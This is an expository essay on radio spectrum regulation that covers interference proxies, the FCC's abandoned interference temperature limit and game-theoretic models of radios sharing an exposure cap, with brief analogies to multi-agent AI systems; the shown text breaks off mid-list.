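# Limiting harm to third parties by measurable proxies when several optimizers share an environment: lessons from radio spectrum rules

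## Third parties, optimizers and measures of harm

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies used for broadcasting, telephony, satellite navigation, radar and other services. Many users share it, and a signal that one user sends to its customers also reaches other people's equipment, where it can drown out the signal they want. Governments have regulated this interference since the early 1900s. They have limited how much power a transmitter may use, how much unwanted energy may reach a receiver and, more recently, how much service a protected user may lose.

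An *optimizer* is an agent, such as a radio, a firm or an AI system, that chooses its actions to score as well as it can on its own objective. Its *principal* is the person or organisation whose goals it serves. Several optimizers in one environment can harm a *third party*, someone they affect who is not the principal of any of them. No agent works on the third party's behalf, so protection has to come from a rule that limits something measurable. Usually that is a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the harm that matters. People who build systems of many AI agents now have to choose such proxies with little experience, while radio regulators have decades of it, including experience with limits they later gave up.

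### Harm at the receiver, rules at the transmitter

Suppose four wireless networks share a valley. Each network's software adjusts power and channel to give its own subscribers the fastest connection it can. A dish on the hillside collects a faint satellite signal for someone else. The dish was there first, so its owner is the *incumbent*, the existing user whom newcomers must protect. If the four networks together spoil the dish's reception, none of them has any sign of it, because their subscribers are content and their own measurements look fine.

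The power that each network transmits only partly determines how much it affects reception at the dish. A ridge may block most of the energy. The dish may point away from the valley, have a good filter, or receive a satellite signal so strong that a little extra noise makes no difference. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates non-federal radio use in the United States, issued principles for managing spectrum in 2023. According to a law firm's summary, TLP's *FCC Releases Policy Statement on Spectrum Management* (2023), the FCC recognised in them that receiver characteristics can matter as much as transmitter characteristics, and that nobody can guarantee zero risk of an occasional interruption.

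Rules have nonetheless mostly governed transmitters, for practical reasons. A laboratory can test a transmitter before it goes on sale. Receivers emit little that an inspector could detect, and for many kinds nobody keeps a record of where they are. The law also focuses on the source of interference. In 1968 Congress gave the FCC power over the manufacture, import and sale of devices capable of causing harmful interference. The FCC (2023) described its new principles as part of an effort to shift its framework towards covering both transmitters and receivers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that the FCC had not identified goals or strategies for carrying out the principles.

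### Decibels, the noise floor and I/N

Radio engineers compare powers in decibels (dB) because those powers differ enormously. A power ratio R equals 10 × log₁₀(R) decibels. Ten times the power is 10 dB, a hundred times is 20 dB, double is about 3 dB and a quarter is about −6 dB.

Every receiver has a *noise floor*, the background power N from its own electronics and its surroundings. A wanted signal has to exceed that floor by some margin. Unwanted signals of power I raise the total background to N + I. The ratio I/N, usually given in decibels, measures the size of this increase.

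Take an I/N of −6 dB. As a plain ratio that is 10^(−0.6), or about 0.25, so the interference adds 25% to the noise. The floor rises by 10 × log₁₀(1.25), which is about 1 dB. The same two steps give the other rows:

| I/N | Added to the noise | Rise in the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100% | 3 dB |
| −6 dB | 25% | 1 dB |
| −10.5 dB | 9% | 0.4 dB |
| −12.2 dB | 6% | 0.25 dB |
| −20 dB | 1% | 0.04 dB |

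None of these figures measures harm. CEPT's *Interference calculations in generic systems*, a guide from the association of European regulators, works through a case in which interference 6 dB below the noise raises the noise floor by 1 dB. The interference is tolerable because the wanted signal has plenty of margin and loses only 1 dB of it. A receiver at the edge of coverage, with only half a decibel of margin, could lose its link at the same interference-to-noise ratio.

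### Three places to put a limit

An *emission limit* applies to what an agent puts out, such as transmitter power. It is the easiest kind of limit to enforce, because an inspector needs only the transmitter and a measuring instrument, and doesn't have to know where the incumbents are or who else is transmitting. But it tracks harm poorly, since the same power limit may be needlessly strict in empty country and far too loose fifty metres from a receiving dish.

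An *exposure limit* applies to what reaches the third party, and is usually expressed as an interference-to-noise ratio (I/N). Applying it requires either measuring the interference at the receiver or calculating it from the location, power and antenna of each transmitter, the terrain in between, and the receiver's position and noise level. An instrument at the receiver measures the total energy arriving there, but that total isn't enough to identify which transmitters it came from.

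An *outcome limit* applies to what the third party loses, such as data throughput or hours of service. This is the closest limit to the harm itself, and enforcing it takes the most knowledge. Besides everything above, the enforcer must know how the particular receiver behaves under interference and how the service would have run without interference, since satellite links also fade in rain. The incumbent holds much of that information and has an interest in the answer. For federal equipment, *Receiver Interference Immunity Issues and Recommendations* (2025), from NTIA, the agency that manages the US government's own radio use, recommends inventorying the makes and models in the field and testing at least a representative subset.

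*Use of a 1-dB Decrease in C/N0 as GPS Interference Protection Criterion*, a background paper written to defend GPS, treats such a programme as hopeless for satellite navigation. Testers would have to run every receiver type in use, in several operating modes, against every possible source of interference. They would also have to choose which outcome to measure, because some users need position while others need time, velocity or heading, and the accuracy they require varies widely. The paper is advocacy, but its objection is serious where receivers vary this much. It is weaker where the protected links are few and well documented, and the FCC (2026) adopted outcome measures, including a 3% loss of throughput, when it replaced its satellite power limits.

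### Limits on each agent and limits on the total

A *per-agent limit* applies to each agent separately, whatever the others do. An *aggregate limit* applies to their combined effect, which is what the dish responds to.

Suppose each of the four networks in the valley produces an I/N of −12 dB at the dish, or about 6% of the noise. The powers add, so together they contribute 25%, or −6 dB. If four more networks arrive with identical equipment, the total reaches 50% and the noise floor is 1.8 dB higher than it would be with no networks, although all eight comply with a per-agent limit of −12 dB. A regulator who sets such a limit is therefore implicitly guessing how many agents there will be.

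Expert recommendations therefore often limit the total interference at a receiver. Many come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations body for radio and telecommunications. For one group of radars, the ITU recommends a limit of −6 dB on the combined interference from several sources. For broadcast reception, the ITU (2014) allows total interference of up to 10% of receiver noise from all services with equal rights in the band, and up to 1% from emissions with no allocation there.

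Regulators who set an aggregate limit must still decide who may use how much of it. The ITU (2006) partly does this for satellite links. It allows interference from all sources to reach 32% of the link's clear-sky noise: 25% for other satellite systems, 6% for other services of equal rank and 1% for everything else, including unlicensed devices. Where the victim system reuses its own frequencies, the satellite share falls to 20% and the total to 27%. The ITU reasons that 1% ought to cover the last group because its users must operate without causing interference anyway; it does not derive the figure from a measurement.

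The allowance is also divided only among classes of user, not among individual systems. The same document treats 6% as the allowance for a single interfering satellite system, so four such systems nearly use up the 25% and a fifth exceeds it. Enforcing the total, unlike enforcing a per-agent limit, requires knowing how many agents are active and how much each contributes at the receiver, and having a rule for cutting one back when another arrives.

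### Harmful interference, a legal standard without a number

The legal standard behind these limits contains no figure. eCFR's *Terms and definitions*, the US text in force in June 2026, defines interference as harmful if it endangers a radionavigation or other safety service, or if it "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service operating within the international regulations. The threshold for harm is thus lower for safety services than for other services. Users' obligations also depend on their rank. CommLawBlog's *Finding the Harm in Harmful Interference* (2009) explains that primary users of a band may not cause harmful interference to each other, secondary users may not cause it to primary users, and unlicensed users may not cause it to either group and must accept it from everyone.

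The wording of the harmful interference rule dates from a 1947 conference in Atlantic City. Tenhula and Frank (2025) traced it through the conference papers in *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"*. The United States had argued that stations could not normally have a frequency to themselves, so governments needed to define "the condition beyond which interference becomes harmful". France wanted a legal basis for complaints and a way to limit excessive ones. On the evening of 25 July, five delegates in a sub-subcommittee met for an hour and adopted a text. The only recorded objection came from the United States and concerned the word "induction", which could have brought household appliances and spark plugs under the rule.

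In 1959, India proposed that the definition should cover interference that "degrades" a service, with a footnote listing three measures of degradation: a lower average speed of message reception, a higher error rate or a lower ratio of signal to interference. The first two measure outcomes and the third measures exposure. India gave no threshold for any of them, so any worsening would have counted. The conference adopted "seriously degrades" and left out the footnote. Tenhula and Frank found no record that the footnote was discussed.

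By 1971 delegates to a conference on space communications were complaining that the definition of "harmful interference" "leads to a purely subjective estimation of the nuisance". The board that registered frequencies already used signal ratios in its technical work, but it told the conference that it had no data on how far those values could slip, and for how long, before degradation became serious. In 1979 governments responded by adding new terms. "Permissible interference" meets published numerical criteria, and "accepted interference" exceeds them by agreement between governments. The definition of "harmful interference" stayed the same, and the French delegate and the chairman of the working group both took it to mean something catastrophic. The definitions leave the wide range between permissible and catastrophic interference to case-by-case judgement.

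The record of the early decades shows small committees short of time and a US regulator that copied their results with almost no deliberation, so it is hard to say that regulators chose to leave "harmful interference" unquantified. Arguments over whether to quantify it came later. The plainest statement in favor of a number is in the FCC's own 2009 notice, quoted by Tenhula and Frank, which says that the definition gives no guidance on how much degradation, or how many interruptions over what period, would count as harmful. Critics blame that gap for uncertainty and delay when new services seek entry. FCC TAC's *Interference Limits Policy* (2013), from the agency's technical advisers, proposed "harm claim thresholds", levels of unwanted signal that an operator would have to show before it could claim harm.

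The same FCC notice observed that what counts as harmful depends on the service, which is a reason not to define harm by a number. An interruption that hardly bothers someone watching video may matter a great deal to a fire brigade. Tenhula and Frank also defend the definition on legal grounds, because it has elements that parties can plead and prove, much as they do in negligence or nuisance cases. That is reasonable for a dispute between two operators after the event, but it doesn't help a transmitter that must choose its power in the next millisecond.

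The GPS background paper objects that a limit set at the level of harmful interference comes too late, because the victim's system is by then already degraded beyond normal function. It recommends that regulators hold interference to a lower protection criterion, which for GPS is a 1 dB rise in the noise floor from all outside sources combined. The numerical limit would thus apply to exposure, well below the level of harm, and "harmful interference" would remain an unquantified term for severe cases. US practice has often used a similar arrangement, with a numerical proxy for everyday compliance backed by a duty not to cause harmful interference. In 2002, an FCC task force likewise defended the flexible definition while recommending a numerical supplement, the "interference temperature", which the agency proposed in 2003 and dropped in 2007.

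### Goodhart's law

Any such proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A proxy may track harm well until someone has a reason to manipulate it. An optimizer constrained by the limit searches for states that keep the proxy low and raise its own score, regardless of the harm. A good enough search can find such states without any ill will. Suppose the networks in the valley must keep their average I/N at the dish to −6 dB, and the dish has 3 dB of margin. Steady transmission at the limit uses 1 dB of that margin, and the link holds. If the networks' software finds that its subscribers do better with short bursts, at ten times the power for a tenth of the time, the average is unchanged, but the noise floor rises by about 5.5 dB during each burst and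 the link drops.

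## Interference temperature: the limit proposed in 2003 and dropped in 2007

In November 2002, the FCC's Spectrum Policy Task Force, a staff group, recommended a limit on *interference temperature* in its *Report* (2002). Interference temperature measures the total unwanted energy at a receiver from all sources, so the limit would have been both an exposure limit and an aggregate limit. The FCC proposed a trial in two bands in 2003 but dropped the idea in 2007, before any trial had taken place.

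### The task force's case for measuring at the receiver

One of the task force's working groups set out the reasoning in the FCC's *Report of the Interference Protection Working Group* (2002). The number of radios was growing. Sprint, a telephone company, told the group that US mobile customers had nearly quadrupled in six years, to 128 million, and a trade association counted almost 36 million cordless phones sold in 2001. The FCC had mostly dealt with newcomers one at a time, often relying on tests of each new kind of signal against each existing kind, so the number of tests grew with every new format. Two broadcasters' associations also complained that this approach ignored the newcomers' combined effect.

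The working group wanted to measure interference as well as predict it. Instruments it called "thermometers" would monitor the unwanted energy around protected receivers, and nearby transmitters would adjust to the readings. With a cap on that energy, incumbents would know the worst conditions they had to design for. Wherever the readings stayed below the cap, newcomers could add energy up to it. According to InternetNews' *Task Force Calls for Modernized Spectrum Policy*, the task force wanted a separate cap for each band, with users below it free to "operate more flexibly".

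A single limit had to satisfy two groups with opposite interests. A year later, the FCC said it expected licensees to want the limit low and makers of unlicensed devices to want it high.

The working group also argued that the technology for sensing and reacting to interference already existed, citing the power control in Sprint's network as one example. When interference at the receiver rises, a transmitter in that network raises its power to compensate. A radio under an interference cap would have to lower its power instead. The example shows that radios can sense their surroundings and respond, but Sprint designed the response to serve its own customers.

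### Expressing unwanted power in kelvin

The FCC's *Notice of Inquiry and Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2003) defined interference temperature as the power from unwanted transmitters and noise sources at a receiver, per unit of bandwidth, converted into kelvin:

T = P / (k × B)

Here P is the unwanted power in watts, B is the bandwidth in hertz and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Warm objects give off radio noise in proportion to their temperature, so engineers describe any noise by the temperature that would produce it, even though the noise does not heat the receiver.

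Suppose a satellite's antenna picks up 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts of unwanted power across a 20 MHz channel. Dividing by 20 million hertz gives 5.4 × 10⁻²² watts per hertz, and dividing that by Boltzmann's constant, k, gives about 39 K. This adds about 8% to the noise temperature of a 500 K receiver. The ratio of added temperature to existing temperature, written ΔT/T, equals the interference-to-noise ratio, I/N, so a ΔT/T of 5% is an I/N of −13 dB.

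Satellite engineers and radio astronomers had long used such temperatures, as NTIA's *Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2004) pointed out. Their receivers are very far from the sources, so one figure describes the incoming energy well. The FCC's new idea was to write limits on these temperatures into its rules, for receivers on the ground as well, and to use live readings to decide which transmitters could operate.

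Interference temperature is an average, though, so networks that transmit in short bursts are again a problem. In a 1982 study, NTIA's research laboratory found that impulsive noise could degrade a simple digital receiver more than steady noise with the same mean temperature. GPS receivers tolerate brief pulses better than a continuous tone, so no single correction to the average would suit both kinds of receiver. The reading also depends on the instrument's settings. When the laboratory measured microwave ovens, one common averaging technique gave results tens of decibels below the peak readings.

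### Three ways to take the reading

The simplest arrangement in the 2003 notice needed no equipment outside the device. Each device would measure the temperature at its own antenna, add the effect of its own signal and transmit only if the result was below the limit for that place. But the receiver that needs protection is somewhere else. A hill could shield the device from other transmitters and lower its reading, while a dish with a clear view of those transmitters still received all their signals. To work out its own effect at the dish, the device would need to know where the dish is and which way it points. It would also have to separate the licensed signal from the unwanted ones. NTIA warned that this takes detailed knowledge of the licensed signal and could discourage licensees from changing it. And if a hundred devices took readings at the same quiet moment, each would add only its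 own signal to the reading, so together they could exceed the limit.

For services with few receivers, such as point-to-point links, the FCC suggested putting the instruments at the protected receivers. They would report to a central site, which would compute a temperature profile of the region and broadcast it, perhaps with instructions about who could transmit on which frequencies. This comes closest to measuring the right quantity, because the instruments are where the harm occurs and can use the incumbent's own antenna. But a measurement of total interference still doesn't identify which transmitters caused it.

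The FCC also suggested that satellites could measure total interference and send the result to devices on the ground. NTIA replied that this measurement could protect only the satellite. Devices on the ground are all about equally far from the satellite, so no single device dominates the total it measures, but a single device across the street from a rooftop receiver may cause enough interference to make it lose its signal.

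The most general scheme was a grid of monitoring stations that would scan the bands continuously and broadcast interference temperatures, with their locations, on a dedicated frequency. Each device would then calculate how much its own transmissions would raise the temperature. Alternatively, every radio in a network could carry an interference temperature sensor and a GPS receiver and share its readings.

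Either way, the monitor's antenna differs from the protected receiver's, and NTIA examined the consequences. A monitor at street level receives different signals from an antenna on a tower. A monitor that receives equally from all directions averages out directional differences that matter to a dish pointing one way. If its antenna is vertically polarized, it picks up less than a hundredth of a horizontally polarized signal. If it averages over 5 MHz while the protected receiver uses a 25 kHz channel, a signal filling only that channel appears in the average at a two-hundredth of its strength. Engineers can reduce these errors by scanning in narrower slices of frequency and direction, but each full scan then takes longer, so devices act on older readings. NTIA thought many of these problems could be solved when the monitor and the protected receiver are both stationary, but it had no solution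 for mobile ones.

A device that found the limit had been reached could change frequency, lower its power, reshape its antenna beam or wait. The FCC envisaged stronger measures under central monitoring, including ordering all unlicensed transmitters in an area to stop. For devices that could not react in real time, it suggested restricting sales of further units as the temperature neared the limit, or sending the devices instructions over FM radio and television signals. It asked, without proposing answers, whether devices should start with mild measures or the strongest ones, and when a device that had backed off could resume.

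### The trial proposal

The trial bands were 6525–6700 MHz and 12.75–13.25 GHz, excluding part of the upper band used mainly by mobile broadcasting and cable equipment. Both carried signals up to satellites and along fixed links between ground stations. Their users were typical of third parties who would never buy the new devices: railways, water and energy suppliers, public safety agencies, and satellite systems that supported distress calls at sea and aircraft navigation. In *FCC warming to interference-temperature concept, will proceed cautiously*, Gregson quoted the head of the FCC's engineering office as saying that the first rule was "to do no harm".

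One of the FCC's arguments for these bands was that licensed stations could transmit at levels about 126 dB above the limit for unlicensed devices, so there had to be room for more. This was a comparison of emissions, the approach the new metric was meant to replace. It is little help in predicting interference at a receiver 40 km from its own transmitter and 100 metres from somebody else's.

The FCC proposed to let all unlicensed devices together raise the noise of a satellite link by 5%, slightly less than the 6% at which the ITU requires satellite systems of equal rank to coordinate. In the lower band, the whole link, from the ground through the satellite and back, had a noise temperature of 248 K, so the devices would have been allowed to add 12.4 K. That is equivalent to 39 K at the satellite's receiver, the figure in the example above.

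The FCC then converted the temperature into a number of devices. It assumed that mobile devices would transmit a tenth of the time, that half of all devices would be indoors and that most would use 200 milliwatts or less. On average, each would send about 4 milliwatts towards the satellite. One channel in one satellite beam could then hold 171,544 such devices in the lower band and 739,832 in the upper. The FCC multiplied these figures by the number of channels and polarizations to get totals of about 53 million and 370 million devices across the contiguous United States.

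NTIA accepted the FCC's calculation up to the number of devices per channel but rejected the totals, calculating 3.0 million and 37.0 million instead. For the upper band, multiplying 739,832 devices per channel by 25 channels and 2 polarizations gives 36,991,600, almost exactly a tenth of the published figure. Nothing in the FCC's table accounts for the extra factor of ten.

NTIA also wanted the limit cut from 5% to 1%. The ITU's division of satellite noise leaves 1% for unlicensed devices and other low-ranking sources combined, while the FCC had proposed 5% for unlicensed devices alone. NTIA doubted the assumed mix of devices, which resembled laptops. An internet provider that wanted wide coverage would put stronger transmitters on rooftops and radiate in all directions, so far fewer devices would use up the same allowance.

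This part of the trial had no live monitoring, so the limit was in effect a forecast of how many devices people would buy and how they would use them. The Society of Broadcast Engineers objected that the number and location of the devices "can never be known with certainty", according to TV Technology's *Broadcasters Urge FCC to Keep Unlicensed Operations Out of Licensed Spectrum*.

For ground links, the FCC proposed that each device listen for the link's own signal instead of measuring interference temperature. The device would leave the channel if it picked up more than −64 dBm, or −62 dBm if its own output was below 23 dBm (0.2 watts). dBm means decibels relative to a thousandth of a watt, so −64 dBm is less than half a billionth of a watt. The FCC called the threshold "functionally equivalent" to an interference temperature limit. This equivalence is hard to accept, because the device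 measures the wanted signal at its own position and gets no information about the unwanted energy at the link's receiver.

The FCC's own safety calculation contradicts the listening rule. It found that a device 100 metres from a link's receiver in the lower band could safely transmit at 71 to 91 dB above the level at which it picked up the link. The safe transmit power therefore rises with the strength of the link signal, yet the listening rule silences devices where that signal is strong and lets them transmit where it is faint. By the FCC's figures, a device that picks up the link at −65 dBm could safely emit between 4 and 400 milliwatts, but the FCC was considering allowing up to 4 watts.

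NTIA worked through a typical case in which the device was in the main beam of a link's transmitter, 40 km away in the lower band and 20 km away in the upper. The link's signal reached the device at −110 dBm in the lower band and −95 dBm in the upper, far below the threshold, so the device would have treated the channel as free. If it then transmitted 4 watts at 100 metres from the link's receiver, it would have exceeded the 5% noise criterion by 48 dB in the lower band, a factor of about 60,000. To meet the criterion, it would have had to be 28 km from the receiver.

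The threshold came from work on sharing spectrum with radar. A radar's transmitter and receiver are in the same place, so an obstacle that blocks the radar's signal from reaching a device also weakens the device's signal at the radar. The two ends of a ground link are tens of kilometres apart, so a device that detects no signal may still be next to the link's receiver. Engineers call this the hidden transmitter problem.

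| | 6525–6700 MHz | 12.75–13.25 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Devices at a 5% noise rise, FCC | 53 million | 370 million |
| The same, recalculated by NTIA | 3.0 million | 37.0 million |
| Devices at a 1% noise rise, NTIA | 0.6 million | 7.1 million |
| Listening threshold for stronger devices, FCC | −64 dBm | −64 dBm |
| Link signal at the device, NTIA | −110 dBm | −95 dBm |
| Distance a 4-watt device would need to keep, NTIA | 28 km | 14 km |

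Neither half of the trial would have tested the central idea, which was to control transmitters using live readings of unwanted energy. NTIA observed that the proposals for the two bands addressed none of the technical issues the FCC had raised in the inquiry.

### Whose receiver sets the limit, and who must back off

A temperature limit needs a reference receiver. The FCC asked whether this should be the worst receiver in use or an average one, and whether lower-ranked services should count. NTIA argued for the most sensitive receiver of the most sensitive licensed service, since a limit based on the average would leave the more sensitive half of receivers exposed. In one band near 14.5 GHz, the level that protects radio astronomy is about 72 dB below the level that protects land mobile radio, a factor of about 16 million. For radio astronomy at 608–614 MHz, the limit would be 0.00007 K,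 which NTIA thought no practical monitoring station could measure. Limits this strict would leave newcomers almost nothing, so NTIA wanted such bands excluded.

Several incumbents raised a different worry in response to the task force's report. A cap based on existing equipment might rule out future receivers that are more sensitive, because these are worth building only if the band stays quiet enough to use them.

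Michael Copps, an FCC commissioner who supported the idea, saw that the metric did not determine the right temperature. In a statement attached to the FCC's 2003 notice, he wrote that the only tools for choosing it were the "ill-fitting and ill-defined" concepts of interference and harmful interference. The limit would thus still depend on the old definition, which was not numerical. Copps urged the agency to develop a better standard first, and thought that doing so would make incumbents more comfortable with the metric.

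Assigning responsibility was even harder, because when many devices together exceed the limit, each one's contribution may be tiny. The proposal had no rule for dividing the allowance among devices. The FCC asked whether anyone could assign responsibility to particular devices, and NTIA could not tell whether all of them should switch off, only some percentage should, or every device should lower its power a little.

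NTIA did describe one system that might manage it. Mobile Satellite Ventures, a satellite operator, planned to measure the combined signal of its ground transmitters from orbit and have a central controller turn them down as the total approached a limit. The company stressed that this works only when one system integrates the satellites and the ground network. Similarly, a firm that runs all the AI agents in a market can measure their combined effect and scale each one back, but if the agents belong to rival firms, someone must first have the authority to do so.

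The FCC also did not decide who would pay for the monitors. It suggested the makers and operators of unlicensed devices, their users and "perhaps licensees". Licensees could therefore have ended up paying for monitors whose readings would be used to admit other users to their bands.

The last of the main objections was that users would fill whatever space the cap left. The FCC had illustrated its plan with a graph in which the noise floor had isolated peaks and the cap sat at their height. NTIA read this as permission for the whole floor to rise to the level of the peaks, and pointed out that no measurements stood behind either line. It then showed that a higher floor would not even help the newcomers. In decibels, the strongest signal a newcomer may send is

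P = L₁ + M + N

where N is the background noise, L₁ is the loss on the path to the protected receiver, and M combines the tolerated interference-to-noise ratio with the incumbent's spare margin. The newcomer's own partner receives that signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of

P − L₂ − N = L₁ + M − L₂

where L₂ is the loss on the newcomer's own path. The noise N cancels out. Everyone may transmit more loudly, and everyone has to listen through more noise. NTIA's calculation lets the permitted interference rise with the noise. Under a fixed cap latecomers would do worse, because the remaining headroom shrinks as others use it, and that gives each device a reason to claim its share early.

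Supporters of the limit could argue that noise was rising anyway and that existing rules did not cap the total. The FCC told incumbents that a cap would limit how much interference they could face. It also suggested that a modest rise in noise would generally not amount to harmful interference because designers build in some margin, but this is plausible only for links that have margin to spare.

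NTIA's support was conditional. It agreed that the FCC should work towards numerical standards and that the metric deserved study, but it said compliance with a temperature limit should never become a "safe harbor". A device that caused harmful interference would still have to stop, whatever the temperature reading. NTIA wanted the FCC to survey existing noise levels first, because the best surveys dated from the mid-1990s, before many current wireless services had spread. It also wanted test laboratories to be able to verify adaptive devices before anyone relied on them. It preferred to begin in bands recently transferred from federal use, such as 3650–3700 MHz, which had few incumbents to harm. For the ground links, it suggested dropping the listening rule and using devices that determine their own position and check a database of protected sites.

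### Why the FCC closed the matter

The commissioners disagreed about the pace from the start. Jonathan Adelstein supported the inquiry but thought it "quite premature" to propose rules for two bands before discussing the concept as a whole. The comments were then heavily against the plan. TV Technology's *Broadcast associations oppose ‘interference temperature’ approach under consideration* reported the broadcasters' claim that "not a single commenter" backed the FCC's favoured approach. The broadcasters had licensed spectrum to defend, but according to TV Technology's *MSTV files Reply Comments in Interference Temperature Proceeding*, they added that even advocates of unlicensed devices found serious technical flaws in the approach.

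The FCC's *Order* (2007), released on 4 May 2007, ended the proceeding in three short paragraphs. It gave these reasons:

- Commenters generally argued that the approach was unworkable and would increase interference in the bands where it applied. The FCC cited Qualcomm, Motorola, Nokia, satellite companies, broadcasters and amateur radio operators, among others.
- There was some support, from the technology companies Hypres and Agilent and from a group led by the Prometheus Radio Project, but nobody had supplied specific technical rules that the FCC could adopt.
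- After three and a half years, the notice and the comments on it were out of date.

The FCC's order contains no test results or calculations. The FCC reported commenters' arguments about workability without ruling on them, and closed the matter "without prejudice to its substantive merits", a phrase repeated in the official notice (Federal Register, 2007). CommLawBlog wrote that the FCC now agreed the idea had little merit from the start, but nothing in the order goes that far. NTIA's calculations are strong evidence against the 2003 listening threshold and device totals, but they don't show that a cap on total exposure must fail where the protected receivers are few and fixed and one controller can reduce the transmitters' power.

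Commissioner Copps concurred in the order but voiced concerns about it. In a separate statement, he wrote that the record and academic work both suggested further study would be useful, and noted that the FCC remained free to take up the idea again, in one band or generally.

On the same day the FCC also closed an inquiry into receiver standards that it had opened in March 2003. It had asked how much unwanted energy receivers should withstand, and whether standards or incentives should be used to make them more resistant. Broadcasters said in comments reported in TV Technology's *NAB and ARRL File Comments in FCC Receiver Performance Inquiry* that a mobile network operator controls both its transmitters and its receivers and can adjust each to the other, but a broadcaster has no control over the sets its audience buys. NTIA had urged the FCC to use the inquiry to define the reference receivers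 on which temperature limits would depend. The FCC ended both proceedings without setting a limit on the interference that could reach a receiver or a general standard for how much a receiver should tolerate.

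## How competing radios behave under a shared limit

When the FCC dropped its interference temperature limit in 2007, nobody had seen how radios would behave under one. Engineers kept studying the question with game-theoretic models in which each radio tries to maximize its own data rate, while the radios' combined interference at a protected receiver has to stay below a cap. The models leave out law and lobbying and assume away many measurement problems, so they can't settle whether the FCC's limit would have worked, but they show how such radios would divide a cap and where that division goes wrong.

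### The power-allocation game

A game, in this sense, has players, a set of actions open to each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of action for every player such that no player can raise its own payoff by changing its action alone. Scutari, Palomar and colleagues (2009), in *Flexible Design of Cognitive Radio Wireless Systems*, give the condition in a form equivalent to this:

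uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every other action y open to it

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, xᵢ is its action and x₋ᵢ is everyone else's actions. Under this condition, no player can gain by changing its action alone. Two players might still both gain by changing their actions together, so an equilibrium can be a poor result for everybody.

The players here are newcomer radios, each a transmitter with its own receiver. A radio's action is the way it spreads its power over a set of frequency channels, and its payoff is its data rate. For a single link with ordinary random noise, the highest achievable rate is log₂(1 + SNR) bits per transmission, where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Hong and Luo (2012), in *Signal Processing and Optimal Resource Allocation for the Interference Channel*, extend this to several links whose receivers treat each other's signals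 as noise. Radio i's rate is then

rᵢ = Σₖ log(1 + aᵢᵢ(k) pᵢ(k) / (nᵢ(k) + Σ(j≠i) aⱼᵢ(k) pⱼ(k)))

where pᵢ(k) is the power radio i uses on channel k, nᵢ(k) is the noise at its receiver, and aⱼᵢ(k) is the gain from transmitter j to receiver i, meaning the fraction of the transmitted power that arrives. Each radio also has a power budget, Σₖ pᵢ(k) ≤ Pᵢ. Because of the logarithm, the first watt on a channel buys more data than the tenth.

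Nothing in this game takes the incumbent into account. When Scutari and colleagues simulated six such radios in one cell, constrained only by their power budgets, the radios exceeded the incumbent's interference limit.

### What a shared cap changes

Pang, Scutari and colleagues (2010), in *Design of Cognitive Radio Systems Under Temperature-Interference Constraints*, add the missing constraint. For each channel k,

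Σᵢ gᵢ(k) pᵢ(k) ≤ C(k)

where gᵢ(k) is the gain from radio i to the incumbent's receiver and C(k) is the most interference the incumbent can tolerate there. The model allows several incumbents, each with its own limits per channel and in total. The incumbents choose these limits themselves, and nothing in the model stops one from asking for far less interference than it could stand.

Under a shared cap, the power one radio may use depends on how much the others are using, whereas in an ordinary game each player's permitted actions are fixed in advance. A regulator could avoid this dependence by dividing the cap into individual limits beforehand, but Pang and colleagues raise the usual objections to per-agent limits.

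A small example shows what the coupling does. Two radios use separate channels, so they don't disturb each other, and a dish picks up both. Each radio's payoff is log(1 + p), using natural logarithms. The first radio's gain to the dish is 0.1 and the second's is 0.4, and total exposure may not exceed 1:

0.1 p₁ + 0.4 p₂ ≤ 1

Suppose the second radio transmits at 1.25, which uses half the cap. The first radio always gains from more power, so it goes up to 5, where the cap stops it. The second radio can't raise its power without exceeding the cap and gains nothing by lowering it, so this is an equilibrium. The same argument works for any split that uses up the cap, from powers of 10 and 0 to powers of 0 and 2.5. The dish gets the same protection in every case, but which radio gets to transmit depends on which one started first.

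### A price on exposure

Pang and colleagues make the game tractable by putting a price λ on each unit of exposure. Each radio no longer has to check the shared cap. It maximizes its data rate minus a charge, which for a single channel is

rᵢ − λ gᵢ pᵢ

The price λ cannot be negative, total exposure cannot exceed the cap, and λ × (cap − total exposure) must equal 0. The last condition makes the price zero whenever total exposure is below the cap.

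In the example, each radio raises its power until the benefit of one more unit equals the penalty for it, so 1/(1 + pᵢ) = λ gᵢ. That gives pᵢ = 1/(λ gᵢ) − 1 and an exposure of 1/λ − gᵢ. The two exposures sum to 2/λ − 0.5, and setting this sum to 1 gives λ = 4/3. The powers are then 6.5 and 0.875, and the exposures are 0.65 and 0.35.

The first radio gets nearly twice the exposure of the second because little of its power reaches the dish, so it can send more data per unit of exposure. The price per unit of power is four times as high for the second radio. Here the priced outcome also gives the highest possible sum of payoffs, 2.64, though dividing the cap equally gives 2.60. Giving the whole cap to one radio yields 2.40 or 1.25, depending on which radio gets it.

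The charge can be a term in each radio's objective rather than a payment. In the model of Pang and colleagues, this term keeps the radios within the shared cap. Mathematically, it is the multiplier on that constraint, as in constrained reinforcement learning. But an owner who cares only about data rate would do better by deleting the term from the radio's software, so somebody has to certify the software or collect a real payment.

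### When an equilibrium exists and when it is unique

To prove that the priced game has an equilibrium, Pang and colleagues restate it as a *variational inequality*. Let K be the set of all combinations of powers that respect every budget and every cap, and let F(p) list the slopes of the radios' data rates with respect to their own powers, with the signs reversed. The problem is to find a combination p in K such that

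(q − p)ᵀ F(p) ≥ 0 for every other combination q in K

Because K is convex, closed and bounded, and F is continuous, a solution exists. The multipliers at that solution are the prices that support it, so an equilibrium exists for any gains and any budgets.

Uniqueness takes more. Pang and colleagues show that the equilibrium powers are unique if a certain matrix, built from the gains among the newcomers, is positive definite. Scutari and colleagues give a version that is easier to read. For each transmitter j and each other radio's receiver i, define

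bⱼᵢ = the largest value, over all channels k, of [aⱼᵢ(k) / aⱼⱼ(k)] × [Tⱼ(k) / nᵢ(k)]

where Tⱼ(k) is the noise at receiver j plus everything the transmitters could deliver there at their highest permitted powers. The powers are unique if both of these hold:

- Σ(j≠i) bⱼᵢ < 1 for every receiver i, so that no radio receives too much interference from the others.
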